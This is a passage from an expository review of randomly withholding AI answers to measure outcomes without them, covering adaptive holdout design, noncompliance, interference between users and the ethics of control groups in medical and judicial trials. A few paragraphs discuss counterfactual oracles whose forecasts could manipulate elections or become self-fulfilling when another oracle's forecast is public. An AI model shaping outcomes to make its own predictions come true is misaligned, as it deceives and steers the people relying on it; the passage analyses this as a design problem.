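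In the health example, withholding an answer from a high-risk asker causes half an admission on average. Suppose withholding one from a low-risk asker causes only inconvenience, as bad as a fiftieth of an admission. All three rules in the table give a margin of 2 points.

| Rule for withholding | High-risk withheld | Low-risk withheld | Total | Extra admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same probability for everyone | 173 | 693 | 866 | 87 |
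| By standard deviation only | 269 | 478 | 747 | 134 |
| By standard deviation and cost | 131 | 1,167 | 1,298 | 66 |

Neyman's rule withholds the fewest answers but causes the most harm. Accounting for that harm roughly reverses the probabilities, making low-risk askers more than twice as likely as high-risk askers to have their answers withheld. The adjusted rule withholds 432 more answers than the uniform rule but causes 21 fewer admissions.

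The designer needs to know *σ*(*x*) in advance or estimate it during the experiment. Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, study an experiment that starts with a balanced pilot and then assigns the remaining cases according to the standard deviations estimated in the pilot. They prove that this design beats equal allocation even at modest sample sizes if the standard deviations differ. Many data scientists in industry still use equal allocation because they expect the drawbacks of adapting, including errors in the estimated standard deviations, to cancel the gain. *Efficient Adaptive Experimental Design for Average Treatment Effect Estimation* (2020) adds an outcome model and proves that the excess squared error over an ideal design shrinks faster than 1/*T* when the probabilities adapt. When they stay constant, the excess shrinks only as 1/*T*, the same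 rate as the squared error itself.

Neyman's rule often improves only slightly on an even split. If the aim is to estimate both the 16% rate without answers and the 6% rate with them, the rule reduces the total squared error by only 4%. It requires withholding 61% of the answers, since outcomes vary more among people without one.

### Withholding less as the evidence accumulates

Once the first few hundred cases have shown that answers help, continuing to withhold them at the same rate seems wasteful and perhaps wrong. Bandit algorithms reduce the waste by choosing the better option more often as they learn which one it is. Their designers try to minimize regret, the total expected loss from choosing the worse option. If answers prevent admissions, the regret of a holdout is the expected number of admissions it causes.

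Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, prove that low regret has a price. For any design, there are situations in which

estimation error × √regret ≥ a constant

where the error is in the estimated difference between the two options. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much regret.

The proof compares two possible worlds that differ only in what happens to people without an answer. Suppose 16% of them enter hospital in one world and 18% in the other. Only withheld cases can distinguish the worlds, and the number needed is proportional to one over the square of the gap between these rates. Each withheld case adds to the regret because answers help in both worlds. A design with very little regret therefore has too few withheld cases to distinguish the worlds reliably, and in at least one of them its estimate will often be wrong by half the gap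 or more. Letting an algorithm choose when to withhold doesn't remove this limit, because it can't increase the information in a withheld case.

Simchi-Levi and Wang also give a design that reaches this limit, apart from logarithmic factors. It tries both options until the evidence rules one out, then goes on choosing the losing option for the *t*-th case with probability

1 / (2 × *t* to the power *α*)

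The designer sets *α* between 0, which keeps the choice a coin flip forever, and 1, which nearly minimizes regret. The table applies this schedule to the health questions from the first question, with a true no-answer rate of 16%. Standard errors are for plain IPW, in percentage points.

| *α* | Withheld of 10,000 | Standard error | Withheld of 1 million | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 500,000 | 0.05 |
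| 0.25 | 670 | 1.6 | 21,000 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 4.6 | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 40 | 7 | 40 |

With *α* = 1 the estimate is useless, and more questions don't improve it, because the weights grow as fast as the records. *Privacy Preserving Adaptive Experiment Design* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about effects that differ between kinds of case. Policies that minimize regret yield information about these effects only at a logarithmic rate. *Beyond ATE* (2025) describes a frontier on which a designer can reduce regret only by estimating such effects less accurately, and vice versa.

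The trade-off between regret and error may not hold when people differ enough. According to *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference* (2024), Duan and colleagues argued in 2024 that both can then be as low as possible. Roughly, if answers help some people and harm others, the best rule already withholds some answers, and a model can learn from those cases without withholding more. This doesn't help a hospital whose risk score benefits every kind of patient.

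Lin and colleagues tested three adaptive rules on a combined measure of estimation error and regret. Under all three, the measure falls in proportion to one over the cube root of *N*, so it halves when the number of people grows eightfold. A designer who knew everything in advance and used a fixed allocation would get the same rate. The loss per person in the square-root formula for holdout size also falls at this rate. Adapting doesn't improve the rate, but it is useful because the designer doesn't have to know the right holdout size beforehand.

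Adaptive rules also make the size of the holdout hard to predict. *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that, in its model, some trade-off between low regret and reproducible allocations is unavoidable. An ethics committee that approves a low-regret algorithm may therefore be unable to know in advance how many patients will go without an answer. The paper's algorithm has a setting that accepts more regret for more reproducible allocations.

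### When adapting suits a holdout

Drift is a serious problem for any schedule that withholds less over time. With *α* = 0.5, the system withholds only 1 answer in 2,000 by the millionth question. If the population changed at that point, collecting 1,300 new withheld cases would take more than 4 million further questions. A hospital that refits its score every year needs either a minimum withholding probability or a schedule that restarts each year. The journal version of *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design* allows the baseline outcome to change arbitrarily, but the design then estimates the difference between the options, which has to stay stable.

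Adaptive withholding also needs outcomes to arrive quickly. A news site learns within minutes whether a reader clicked. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which Netflix adaptively assigned about 125,000 visitors over two months. Doctors diagnose pre-eclampsia months after the first scan, so the hospital may have finished withholding for that update before it learns the first outcomes. Simchi-Levi and Wang offer a version for clinical trials that changes the probabilities only between a few large batches. For ASPRE, each five-year holdout would be one batch, and the hospital could use its results to set the size of the next.

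Adapting the withholding rate is most valuable when nobody yet knows whether the answers help. If they turn out to be harmful, a fixed 5% holdout keeps delivering them to the other 95%, whereas a bandit soon withholds most of them.

### Confidence intervals after adaptive withholding

The plain average of the withheld cases is biased when earlier outcomes affect who goes without an answer. Suppose half of all people would enter hospital if they got no answer. A system always withholds the first person's answer, then withholds the second person's with probability 10% if the first enters hospital and 90% if not. Over many repetitions, the admission rate among each repetition's withheld cases averages 60% instead of 50%. This is because a first person who enters hospital is usually the only withheld case, while one who doesn't is usually averaged with a second person, who may be admitted.

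Weighting each case by one over its probability brings the average back to 50%, provided the log records the probability the system actually used for that case. But the usual confidence interval can still be wrong, because it assumes that the estimate is approximately normally distributed with a predictable spread. In an adaptive experiment, later probabilities depend on chance results early on, so the weights may be moderate in one run and very large in another. In Simchi-Levi and Wang's simulations, which repeated each experiment 1,000 times, the estimates stayed centred near the truth as *α* rose, but they spread out and produced more extreme outliers.

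One group of remedies uses estimators that rescale the contributions from different periods so that their variances are similar. *Online Multi-Armed Bandits with Adaptive Inference* (2021) builds such estimators into the algorithm, so that better estimates also lead to better choices during the experiment. *Design-Based Inference for Multi-arm Bandits* (2023) derives intervals from the experimenter's control over the assignment, without assuming that outcomes are independent or that the population stays the same. Analysts can use these intervals during the experiment as well as at the end. The intervals therefore suit a hospital population that changes over time, but they describe only the cases in the experiment, not next year's patients.

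The simplest remedy is to use only the last batch. *Optimal Conditional Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2023) shows that inference from that batch alone is valid, however people made the earlier decisions, if the hospital fixes the probabilities before the batch begins and decides when to stop at least one batch ahead. It also proves that no method can do better without some restriction on how people made the earlier decisions. Discarding the earlier batches loses a lot of useful data in a short experiment, but much less in a yearly holdout, where drift has already made the old cases less useful.

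Testing whether an outcome crosses a threshold is easier than estimating a rate. *Demonstration Experiments* (2026) finds that experimenters running such tests can adapt the sampling almost freely and still get sharp results. A hospital that only wants to know whether its answers prevent at least 5 admissions per 100 people could therefore concentrate on the most informative cases. It would still need a holdout that includes every kind of patient to refit the risk score.

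## When withheld answers still reach people

The sample sizes so far are based on the assumptions that withholding an answer keeps it from the person and that a person's outcome doesn't depend on who else received one. Both assumptions may fail for a popular AI system, because people denied an answer may find it elsewhere or be affected by others who acted on it. An analyst can partly correct for the first problem, but the second usually calls for a different experiment.

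### An offer is not a consultation

Suppose a health service offers an AI answer to one random group and withholds it from another. In the offered group, 60% of people read the answer. In the holdout group, 15% get it elsewhere, perhaps through a relative's account. The event rate is 2.25 percentage points lower in the offered group. This difference is the effect of the offer, and it understates the effect of reading because the random assignment didn't change whether most people read the answer.

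If nobody reads the answer only when denied it, there are three types of people:

| Type | Share | Reads if offered | Reads if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers | 45% | Yes | No |
| Always-takers | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Never-takers | 40% | No | No |

Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of types. Always-takers and never-takers behave the same way in either group, so their outcomes cancel when the analyst subtracts one group's event rate from the other's. The compliers account for the whole difference:

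2.25 points = 0.45 × effect on compliers

The effect on compliers is therefore 2.25 / 0.45 = 5 points. In general, with *R* = 1 for people who read the answer,

effect on compliers = (E[*Y* | *W* = 0] − E[*Y* | *W* = 1]) / (P(*R* = 1 | *W* = 0) − P(*R* = 1 | *W* = 1))

This is an instrumental-variable estimate, with the random offer as the instrument. It estimates what Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist named the local average treatment effect in 1994. In 1996, they and Donald Rubin set out the assumptions in terms of potential outcomes. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) treats trials with imperfect compliance as a leading application.

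Besides random assignment and no interference, the estimate needs three assumptions. The offer must change whether some people read the answer. Nobody may read the answer only when it is withheld, like a patient who would ignore a score if the hospital offered it but look for it if the hospital withheld it. The offer must also affect outcomes only by changing whether people read the answer.

Even a small failure of the last assumption can change the estimate a lot. In the hospital trial behind *Directional AI Advice*, the offer of a chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points. Patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of those visits, so the estimated effect of using it was 27 points. But the hospital also sent these patients a message encouraging them to use the chatbot. If the message alone had lowered prescribing by 1 point among the 83%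 who never opened the chatbot, almost 5 of the 27 points would have come from the message rather than the chatbot's advice.

Researchers can look for such effects among people who ignore the offer. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a trial with customer-service agents at Alibaba, found no statistically significant effects on agents who had access to an AI assistant but never used it. This supports the assumption, though such a test could miss a small direct effect.

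Low readership also makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by 0.45 more than doubles the standard error, so the health service needs about five times as many people as it would if everyone complied. With the hospital's 17.1%, the factor is about 34.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to report the effect of the offer and the effect on compliers separately. A health service deciding whether to launch the system needs the effect of the offer, 2.25 points, because many people will also ignore the answers after the launch. The effect on compliers, 5 points, is more useful to a patient deciding whether to read the answer.

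### What leaks do to the no-answer outcome

Neither number gives *f*, the outcome without the answer, for the whole population. Suppose 85% of the holdout had no answer and their event rate is 20%, which contributes 0.85 × 20% = 17 points to the overall rate. Nobody observed how the other 15% would have fared without the answer, so they could add anything from 0 to 15 points. The no-answer rate for the whole group therefore lies between 17% and 32%, and a larger sample doesn't narrow that range.

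Dropping the 15% and reporting 20% would assume that the 15% face the same risk as everyone else, but people who go out of their way to get a medical answer may well be sicker. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, an instrument is uninformative about always-takers because it never changes what they do.

Extra assumptions can narrow the range. If the answer never causes an event, the always-takers would have had at least as many events without it. If 30% of them have an event despite reading the answer, the lower limit rises from 17% to 21.5%.

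The analyst can also work out the no-answer rate for compliers alone. People who were offered the answer and didn't read it are all never-takers. If 11% of them have an event, never-takers contribute 0.40 × 11% = 4.4 of the 17 points in the holdout. The remaining 12.6 points come from compliers, so their no-answer rate is 12.6 / 0.45 = 28%, compared with 23% when they get the answer. A risk score fitted to compliers would be correct for them, but the hospital could not tell from the data whether it is also correct for always-takers.

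All of this requires knowing who in the holdout got an answer, and people don't always admit it. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve online, with or without an AI assistant. They told everyone not to use outside help, recorded who left the page and saved each draft every minute. Of those with the assistant, 84% used it. In the control group, 31% left the page during the task. The researchers identified 6% of the control group as chatbot users from traces of chatbot text, and suspected another 7% because of sudden jumps in the length of their drafts.

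The 13% estimate could be too low, because someone who consulted a chatbot on a phone would not have left the page. Access to the assistant raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations. Dividing that gain by the 70-percentage-point difference in use between the groups gives an effect on compliers of about 1.8 standard deviations. If more of the control group cheated than the researchers detected, the effect on compliers is larger.

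The system itself can give out an answer it withheld earlier. Rubi and Johannes, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, point out that operators who want an answer will ask again, perhaps in different words. If the system makes a new random draw for each request and withholds 5% of answers, a second attempt succeeds 95% of the time. The system should instead make one draw per person and topic and keep the result until the outcome is known. This is easy for a risk score tied to a patient number, but much harder for a chatbot, which has to recognize rephrased questions.

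### Living among people who got the answer

Even a holdout without leaks can mislead when answers to some people affect others. Suppose a trip across a city takes 40 minutes if nobody sees a traffic forecast. Seeing the forecast saves a driver 2 minutes, and as more drivers see it and avoid the jams, everyone's trip gets shorter:

minutes = 40 − 2 × (1 if this driver sees the forecast) − 6 × (share of drivers who see it)

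| Share who see the forecast | Drivers who see it | Drivers who don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | | 40 |
| 50% | 35 | 37 |
| 95% | 32.3 | 34.3 |
| 100% | 32 | |

Suppose an operator withholds the forecast from a random 5% of drivers and finds that their trips take 34.3 minutes, compared with 32.3 for the rest. The 2-minute difference is exactly the forecast's direct effect. But the trip would take 40 minutes if nobody had a forecast, so even the drivers without one save 5.7 minutes. The operator would credit the system with saving 2 minutes per trip when it saves about 8. Nothing in the data would look wrong, and including more drivers would only make the operator more confident in the wrong figure.

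The error can also make the system look better than it is. Suppose a forecast saves each driver 2 minutes by sending them down side streets, but adds 2 minutes to everyone's trip once those streets fill up. The experiment still shows a 2-minute saving, although the system as a whole saves nothing.

Companies have found errors in both directions. Min, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, tested a change to recommendations and the sharing menu on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. They ran two parallel experiments that differed only in how they chose who got the change. They measured a 7.8% increase in sharing when they randomized individual users, and a 26.6% increase when they randomized whole clusters of users who interact with one another. People who receive a video often send one back, so in the first experiment the change also raised sharing in the control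 group, which hid much of the effect.

The larger figure may still be too low. Only 44.7% of sharing on the platform happened within clusters, and the experiments covered 2% of users. Most videos that treated users shared outside their cluster would therefore have gone to people without the change.

Interference exaggerated the measured effect of higher guest fees on the rental site Airbnb. In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020) compared higher and lower fees, randomizing some listings individually and others in clusters of similar listings. A guest put off by a higher fee can book a similar listing with a lower one, which counts as a loss for one group and a gain for the other. Holtz and colleagues estimate that 32.6% of the measured loss of bookings came from this interference.

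They also tested a new algorithm for suggesting prices to hosts, who were free to ignore it. Randomizing listings individually showed a significant loss of bookings. Randomizing clusters of listings showed a smaller loss that could have been due to chance. By these estimates, 54% of the first loss was due to interference, but the experiment was too small to confirm that there was any interference. When many people ignore the answers, the average effect shrinks and interference becomes harder to detect.

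### Withholding from whole groups

The obvious remedy is to withhold answers from everyone in a randomly chosen clinic, city or company. If people mostly affect others within their own group, a group without answers shows what happens when nobody has them. In the traffic example, cities without a forecast would average 40 minutes.

The cost is precision, because people in the same group have similar outcomes. For groups of equal size *m*, the experiment needs

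1 + *ρ* × (*m* − 1)

times as many people as one that randomizes individuals, where *ρ* is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups. Estimating the 16% admission rate to within 2 points took about 1,300 withheld answers. If the health service withholds by clinic, with 100 patients in each and *ρ* = 0.05, it needs about 7,700 patients in 77 clinics. Enrolling more patients per clinic barely helps, because each clinic still supplies only one draw.

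Data from before the experiment can recover much of the lost precision. Min and colleagues used earlier behaviour to predict how many users would keep returning to the app, then measured departures from that prediction. After 28 days, the unadjusted estimate was a gain of 0.169% (confidence interval −0.317% to 0.655%). The adjusted estimate was 0.122% (0.001% to 0.244%), so the adjustment removed 94% of the variance. A hospital could do the same with last year's event rate at each clinic, provided the differences between clinics persist from year to year.

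### Switching answers on and off

An operator with only a few cities can reuse them by switching the answers on and off at random, a design called a switchback. Pankratev (2026), in *Powerful Switchback Experiments*, works out the cost for marketplaces such as DoorDash, the delivery company where he works. A cell is one region in one time period, and the draw applies to everyone in it. From his variance formula, the amount of data needed, as a multiple of an experiment that randomizes individuals, is

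1 + *n* × *S* × (1 + *cv*²)

where *n* is the average number of observations per cell. *S* is the share of the variation that comes from shocks common to a region, a period or a cell, such as a storm. The coefficient of variation, *cv*, measures how unequal the cells are in size.

For a busy marketplace with uneven regions, Pankratev considers it typical to have 20 observations per cell, 20% of the variation from shared shocks and a *cv* of 1.5. The multiple is then 14, whereas it would be 5 if the cells were of equal size. Doubling the observations per cell raises the multiple to 27, so the extra data add almost nothing. The operator needs more regions or periods instead.

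The formula assumes outcomes in a period depend only on whether answers are shown in that period. Traffic jams clear within hours, so a city could switch its forecast on and off daily. An epidemic forecast that changes behaviour this week affects infections for weeks afterwards. Its operator would need periods of several months and would have to discard the start of each, which leaves few random draws.

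### Varying the share who get answers

Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran proposed a design in 2008 that measures both direct and spillover effects. To apply it to a forecast, the operator randomly assigns each city a share of residents who will receive the forecast, then randomly selects that share of residents. Comparing people with and without the forecast in the same city gives the direct effect. Comparing people without the forecast across cities with different shares gives the spillover.

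In the traffic example, drivers without the forecast take 37 minutes in cities where half the drivers see it and 34.3 minutes where 95% do. A straight line through these points reaches 40 minutes at a share of zero, which is the correct answer, although no city went without a forecast. This extrapolated estimate has a standard error 2.4 times that of the average for one set of cities. It also assumes that travel time falls linearly as the share rises. If the spillover had already reached 5.7 minutes when half the drivers saw the forecast, drivers without it would average 34.3 minutes in both sets of cities, and the operator would conclude that there was no spillover. Including some cities with no forecast removes the need to extrapolate.

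*Directional AI Advice* used a version of this design. The researchers first randomly divided 179 physicians into 117 who would see some patients with chatbot access and 62 who would see none. They then randomly chose which of the first group's patients got access. Patients without access had similar outcomes in both groups, so the researchers found no sign that seeing patients with access changed how physicians treated the others. But only about 1 in 12 of the first group's patients in the study had used the chatbot, so the result provides little evidence about what would happen if nearly all of them did.

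### Events that happen only once

A forecast of an election or a central bank's next decision reaches a whole country, and there is only one outcome to learn from. Inverse propensity weighting still gives an estimate that is right on average, but it is too imprecise to be useful. For example, if a forecaster flips a coin to decide whether to publish, the estimated probability that rates would rise without the forecast is 200% if the forecast is withheld and rates rise, and 0% in every other case.

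Randomizing over many events gives a usable average. Estimating a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 hidden forecasts. If a forecaster hid half its forecasts for a central bank that sets rates eight times a year, it would need 24 years to reach 96, and by then the economy would have changed. It could reach 96 sooner by pooling elections, court rulings and rate decisions. The result would be the average influence of its forecasts across that mixture, and could not show whether a particular forecast decided an election.

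For a single election, the forecaster can still randomize which voters see the forecast. Hiding it from some voters shows whether seeing it changes their own turnout when most of the country has seen it. To add up these individual effects and estimate the election result without a forecast, the forecaster would have to assume that voters don't influence one another and that parties and donors ignored the forecast. Withholding the forecast by region would relax the assumption about voters, but news of it would soon spread between regions.

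Randomly hiding answers still removes a counterfactual oracle's incentive to manipulate the election, even for a single event, because nobody has to estimate an average.

### Several systems answering one question

When several AI systems answer the same question, withholding one system's answer measures only what that system adds to the others. Suppose either of two chatbots would persuade a high-risk asker to see a doctor, which cuts the risk of hospital admission from 60% to 10%. If one chatbot's answer is withheld, the asker follows the other's and the risk stays at 10%. Each company's holdout would correctly show that its chatbot makes no difference, yet removing both would raise the risk to 60%.

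To learn about the 60%, the companies need askers who got neither company's answer. If each withholds 5% of answers independently, both withhold only 0.25% of the time, so collecting 1,300 such cases takes 520,000 questions. If they share one random draw, so both withhold together, 26,000 questions are enough. But competitors may not want to coordinate, and a third chatbot would spoil the result.

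Hiding an oracle's answer also no longer protects against self-fulfilling forecasts when another oracle's answer is public. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world where its own forecast is hidden but the other's is public, so the two can converge on a forecast that comes true because people believe it.

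In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, an invented company earns 6 if nobody sees a forecast. If two oracles each hide 5% of their forecasts independently, then when one oracle's forecast is hidden and earns a reward, the other's is still public 95% of the time. Hiding therefore achieves little, and both oracles settle on forecasts of about 10.0, close to the 10.5 that naive retraining reached. If a shared random draw hides both forecasts together, both oracles return to forecasting 6.

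Systems can also affect one another through training data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They studied a global recommendation system that tested an algorithm favouring recent content in randomly chosen countries. In the other countries, people engaged more with recent content where their past viewing overlapped more with that of the treated countries. The old algorithm had apparently learned from data that the new one generated.

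This can make the worse algorithm win a test. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) compares an algorithm that always picks the option with the best results so far with one that sometimes tries others. On its own, the first can get stuck on a poor option, and its total loss then grows in proportion to the number of decisions. When the two share data, the first learns the best option from the second's experiments without bearing the losses from them. Its total loss then stays below a fixed limit, and it appears to be the better algorithm. An operator who used such a test to decide whether to randomize answers could wrongly conclude that randomizing is a waste.

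Training each algorithm only on its own group's data removes the bias. But Brennan and colleagues warn that both algorithms then perform worse because they have less data, perhaps by different amounts, especially if one group is smaller. Li and colleagues suggest a less demanding check, raising the apparent winner's share of traffic in steps. If overall results get worse as its share grows, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm.

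### When nobody works without AI

After years of use, few people may still be able or willing to go without AI answers. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programming. Starting in August 2025, 57 experienced developers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

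Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One finished none of the tasks on which METR had disallowed AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

Among 10 developers from an earlier study, AI appeared to shorten tasks by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. Among the new recruits, it appeared to shorten them by 4%. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the missing tasks are those for which developers expected AI to help most. The random draw still identifies the average effect on the tasks developers were willing to submit, but only if they finish those tasks regardless of the result. If they abandon some after the draw, the analyst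 must again use worst-case ranges.

METR is considering higher pay, shorter experiments and tasks that it chooses itself. These steps could bring back the missing tasks and people, but not the habits that developers had before AI. An operator who wants to measure lasting changes has to randomize at the launch and keep some hospitals or regions without the system for years. Even those places would change as their staff trained elsewhere and followed new guidelines written as if everyone had the system.

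Random withholding cannot produce cases from a world where AI was never built, as Rubi and Johannes note about training oracles. But a hospital that updates a risk score needs only today's *f*, which a holdout can measure for as long as doctors agree to work without the score.

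## What withholding costs and whether it is acceptable

A holdout lasts only as long as doctors and patients accept it, and whether they should depends first on what people lose by going without an AI answer. Randomized trials of access to AI help measure this loss directly. People without AI did worse in some trials, the same in others, and better in a few.

### What the control groups lost

The clearest example of a loss from withholding AI comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system decided whether a mammogram needed one reader or two and helped the readers spot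 cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were equally common in both groups.

It is less clear how much this harmed the control group. The published rates imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI than without it (338 versus 262). But the control group had only about 11 more interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. The rates were 1.76 per 1,000 women in the control group and 1.55 in the AI group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So for most of the women whose cancers the standard reading missed, the harm was probably a later diagnosis, and some of those cancers might never have caused trouble.

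Going without an AI tutor seems to have helped students in one trial and hurt them in another. Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomized 30 instructors with 2,379 students at the University of Maryland (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access to the tutor. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors design their own AI tools and randomly chose which classes got them immediately and which got them a term later (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*). The tools raised exam scores by 0.32 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59).

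In the Maryland study, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations across all courses, but Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor. If the whole drop came from those students, their grades fell by about 1.9 standard deviations on average, enough to move an average student into the bottom 3%. It is more likely that offering the tutor affected classes in some other way, or that the two groups of instructors differed by chance. Li and colleagues credit their better result to letting instructors design the tools, but they had no comparison group with a standard tool, so their trial can't confirm this.

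In Dane County, Wisconsin, officials withheld a risk score from judges in half of all cases, with no detectable harm. The score uses age and criminal record to predict whether a person will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that clerks calculated the score for everyone but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. In the first 1,891 cases, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the arrestees did next. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the judge made wrong decisions just as often with the score as without it, and that following its recommendations automatically would have led to more mistakes.

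The final results are similar. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. Among arrestees the score rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 55% had to post cash bail when the court saw the score, compared with 42% when it did not. Withholding the score gave these people a small advantage. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

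The most troubling result comes from alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often overlook. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of a pop-up alert on 6,030 patients in six American hospitals. For about half of the patients, the software logged each alert without showing it to anyone. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the patients with visible alerts had got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of the others. But at the two hospitals that do not train doctors, 15.6% of patients with visible alerts died (59 deaths), compared with 8.6% of those without (33 deaths).

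Chance may explain much of this gap. The two hospitals had only 765 of the patients, and Wilson and colleagues had not planned to group hospitals by whether they train doctors. They reviewed every death at the two hospitals and found no way in which the alerts could have caused the difference. Even so, these figures do not suggest that patients were worse off without alerts.

### Nobody knows the cost beforehand

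Wilson and colleagues had expected the alerts to help, as most of the earlier evidence suggested. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* notes that seven of ten non-randomized studies of kidney alerts reported better patient outcomes. The three randomized trials found less benefit and, in places, possible harm. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, although the kidney injury was less likely to get worse.

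A hospital can therefore reliably estimate the harm from withholding the AI's answers only after someone has withheld them. The estimate also goes out of date, because the harm depends on how staff respond to the system and on what they would do without it, and both can change. So an ethics committee cannot get proof that a holdout will do little harm before the holdout is run.

Organizations often don't wait for such results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that Dane County would provide the score in all eligible cases from 3 January 2020. The final report came four years later and found no benefit.

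### Uncertainty, proven help and the duty to learn

The standard condition in medical ethics for randomizing patients is that experts are honestly uncertain or divided about which option is better, a state Benjamin Freedman called clinical equipoise in 1987. No patient then receives care that the profession knows to be worse. All the trials above could plausibly meet this condition, because nobody had shown that the AI help worked in those settings.

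A yearly holdout has more difficulty meeting it because its purpose is to update a score that people already believe is useful. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues defend the holdout because it lowers total harm, but a critic can accept their arithmetic and still object that a doctor's duty is to the current patient. On this view, a hospital that knows a score would help a woman must not withhold it for the sake of women who will be pregnant next year.

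Drift weakens the objection. A hospital updates its score because the population has changed, and the more it has changed, the less sure anyone can be that the old score still helps. In the extreme case, equipoise returns, and the hospital can test the old score and collect data for a new one at the same time. But across a wide middle range, a score is out of date and still clearly better than nothing. The ASPRE calculation falls in this range, with 41 extra cases of pre-eclampsia expected in the holdout group. In such cases, a hospital needs some other justification for withholding the score, such as the patients' consent.

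In a talk called *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, Meyer (2019) argues that health systems, schools, businesses and governments often have an ethical obligation to find out what their policies do, because they control whether anyone can randomize. This obligation would complement the duty to avoid withholding proven help. Wilson and colleagues note, for example, that many American health systems and Britain's National Health Service had introduced kidney alerts with little evidence that patients benefited. No committee had to approve giving the alerts to everyone, yet if they did cause deaths at some hospitals, that was more dangerous than randomly withholding them from some patients.

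### When patients are not asked

Wilson and colleagues did not ask their patients for consent. *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (BMJ, 2021), which Wilson wrote, gives the three conditions for going without it. A study must not infringe the patients' rights or welfare, must be impractical to run with consent, and must involve no more than minimal risk. Wilson's trial easily met the second condition, because asking for consent would have meant telling patients in the control group that they had a kidney injury and then asking them not to mention it to their doctors. International guidelines on health research set similar conditions and add that the research must have important social value.

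The third condition also seemed easy to meet, since the alert only repeated information already in the patient's record. After the deaths, Wilson was no longer sure. If such a study poses more than minimal risk, researchers may be unable to run it, although a hospital can still switch on the same alert for everyone without real oversight.

Wilson's control patients received the care they would have had anyway. Once a system is in routine use, ordinary care includes its answers, so the committee reviewing a holdout has to assess the risk of taking them away. The better the system, the harder it is to call that risk minimal. A hospital might therefore get a waiver for a holdout from a mediocre alert but be refused one for a score that prevents a serious illness, even though the second holdout may benefit future patients more.

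Monitoring can limit the damage if it covers the sites and groups where harm is likely to occur. In the kidney trial, an independent board checked the results four times, but it did not analyse the hospitals separately, and the main interim analysis took place before the two non-teaching hospitals joined. According to *Researchers and IRBs reconsider minimal risk after trial results*, an external board will decide at set points whether later work should continue. For a holdout, such a board should compare withheld and delivered cases at each site and in each risk group.

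### What people object to

People may object even to a harmless experiment. *Policy evaluation by randomized trials may provoke greater objections* (2019) summarizes 16 studies by Meyer and colleagues, with 5,873 participants and nine kinds of policy. Participants often approved of applying either of two untested policies to everyone, but disapproved of an experiment to find out which was better.

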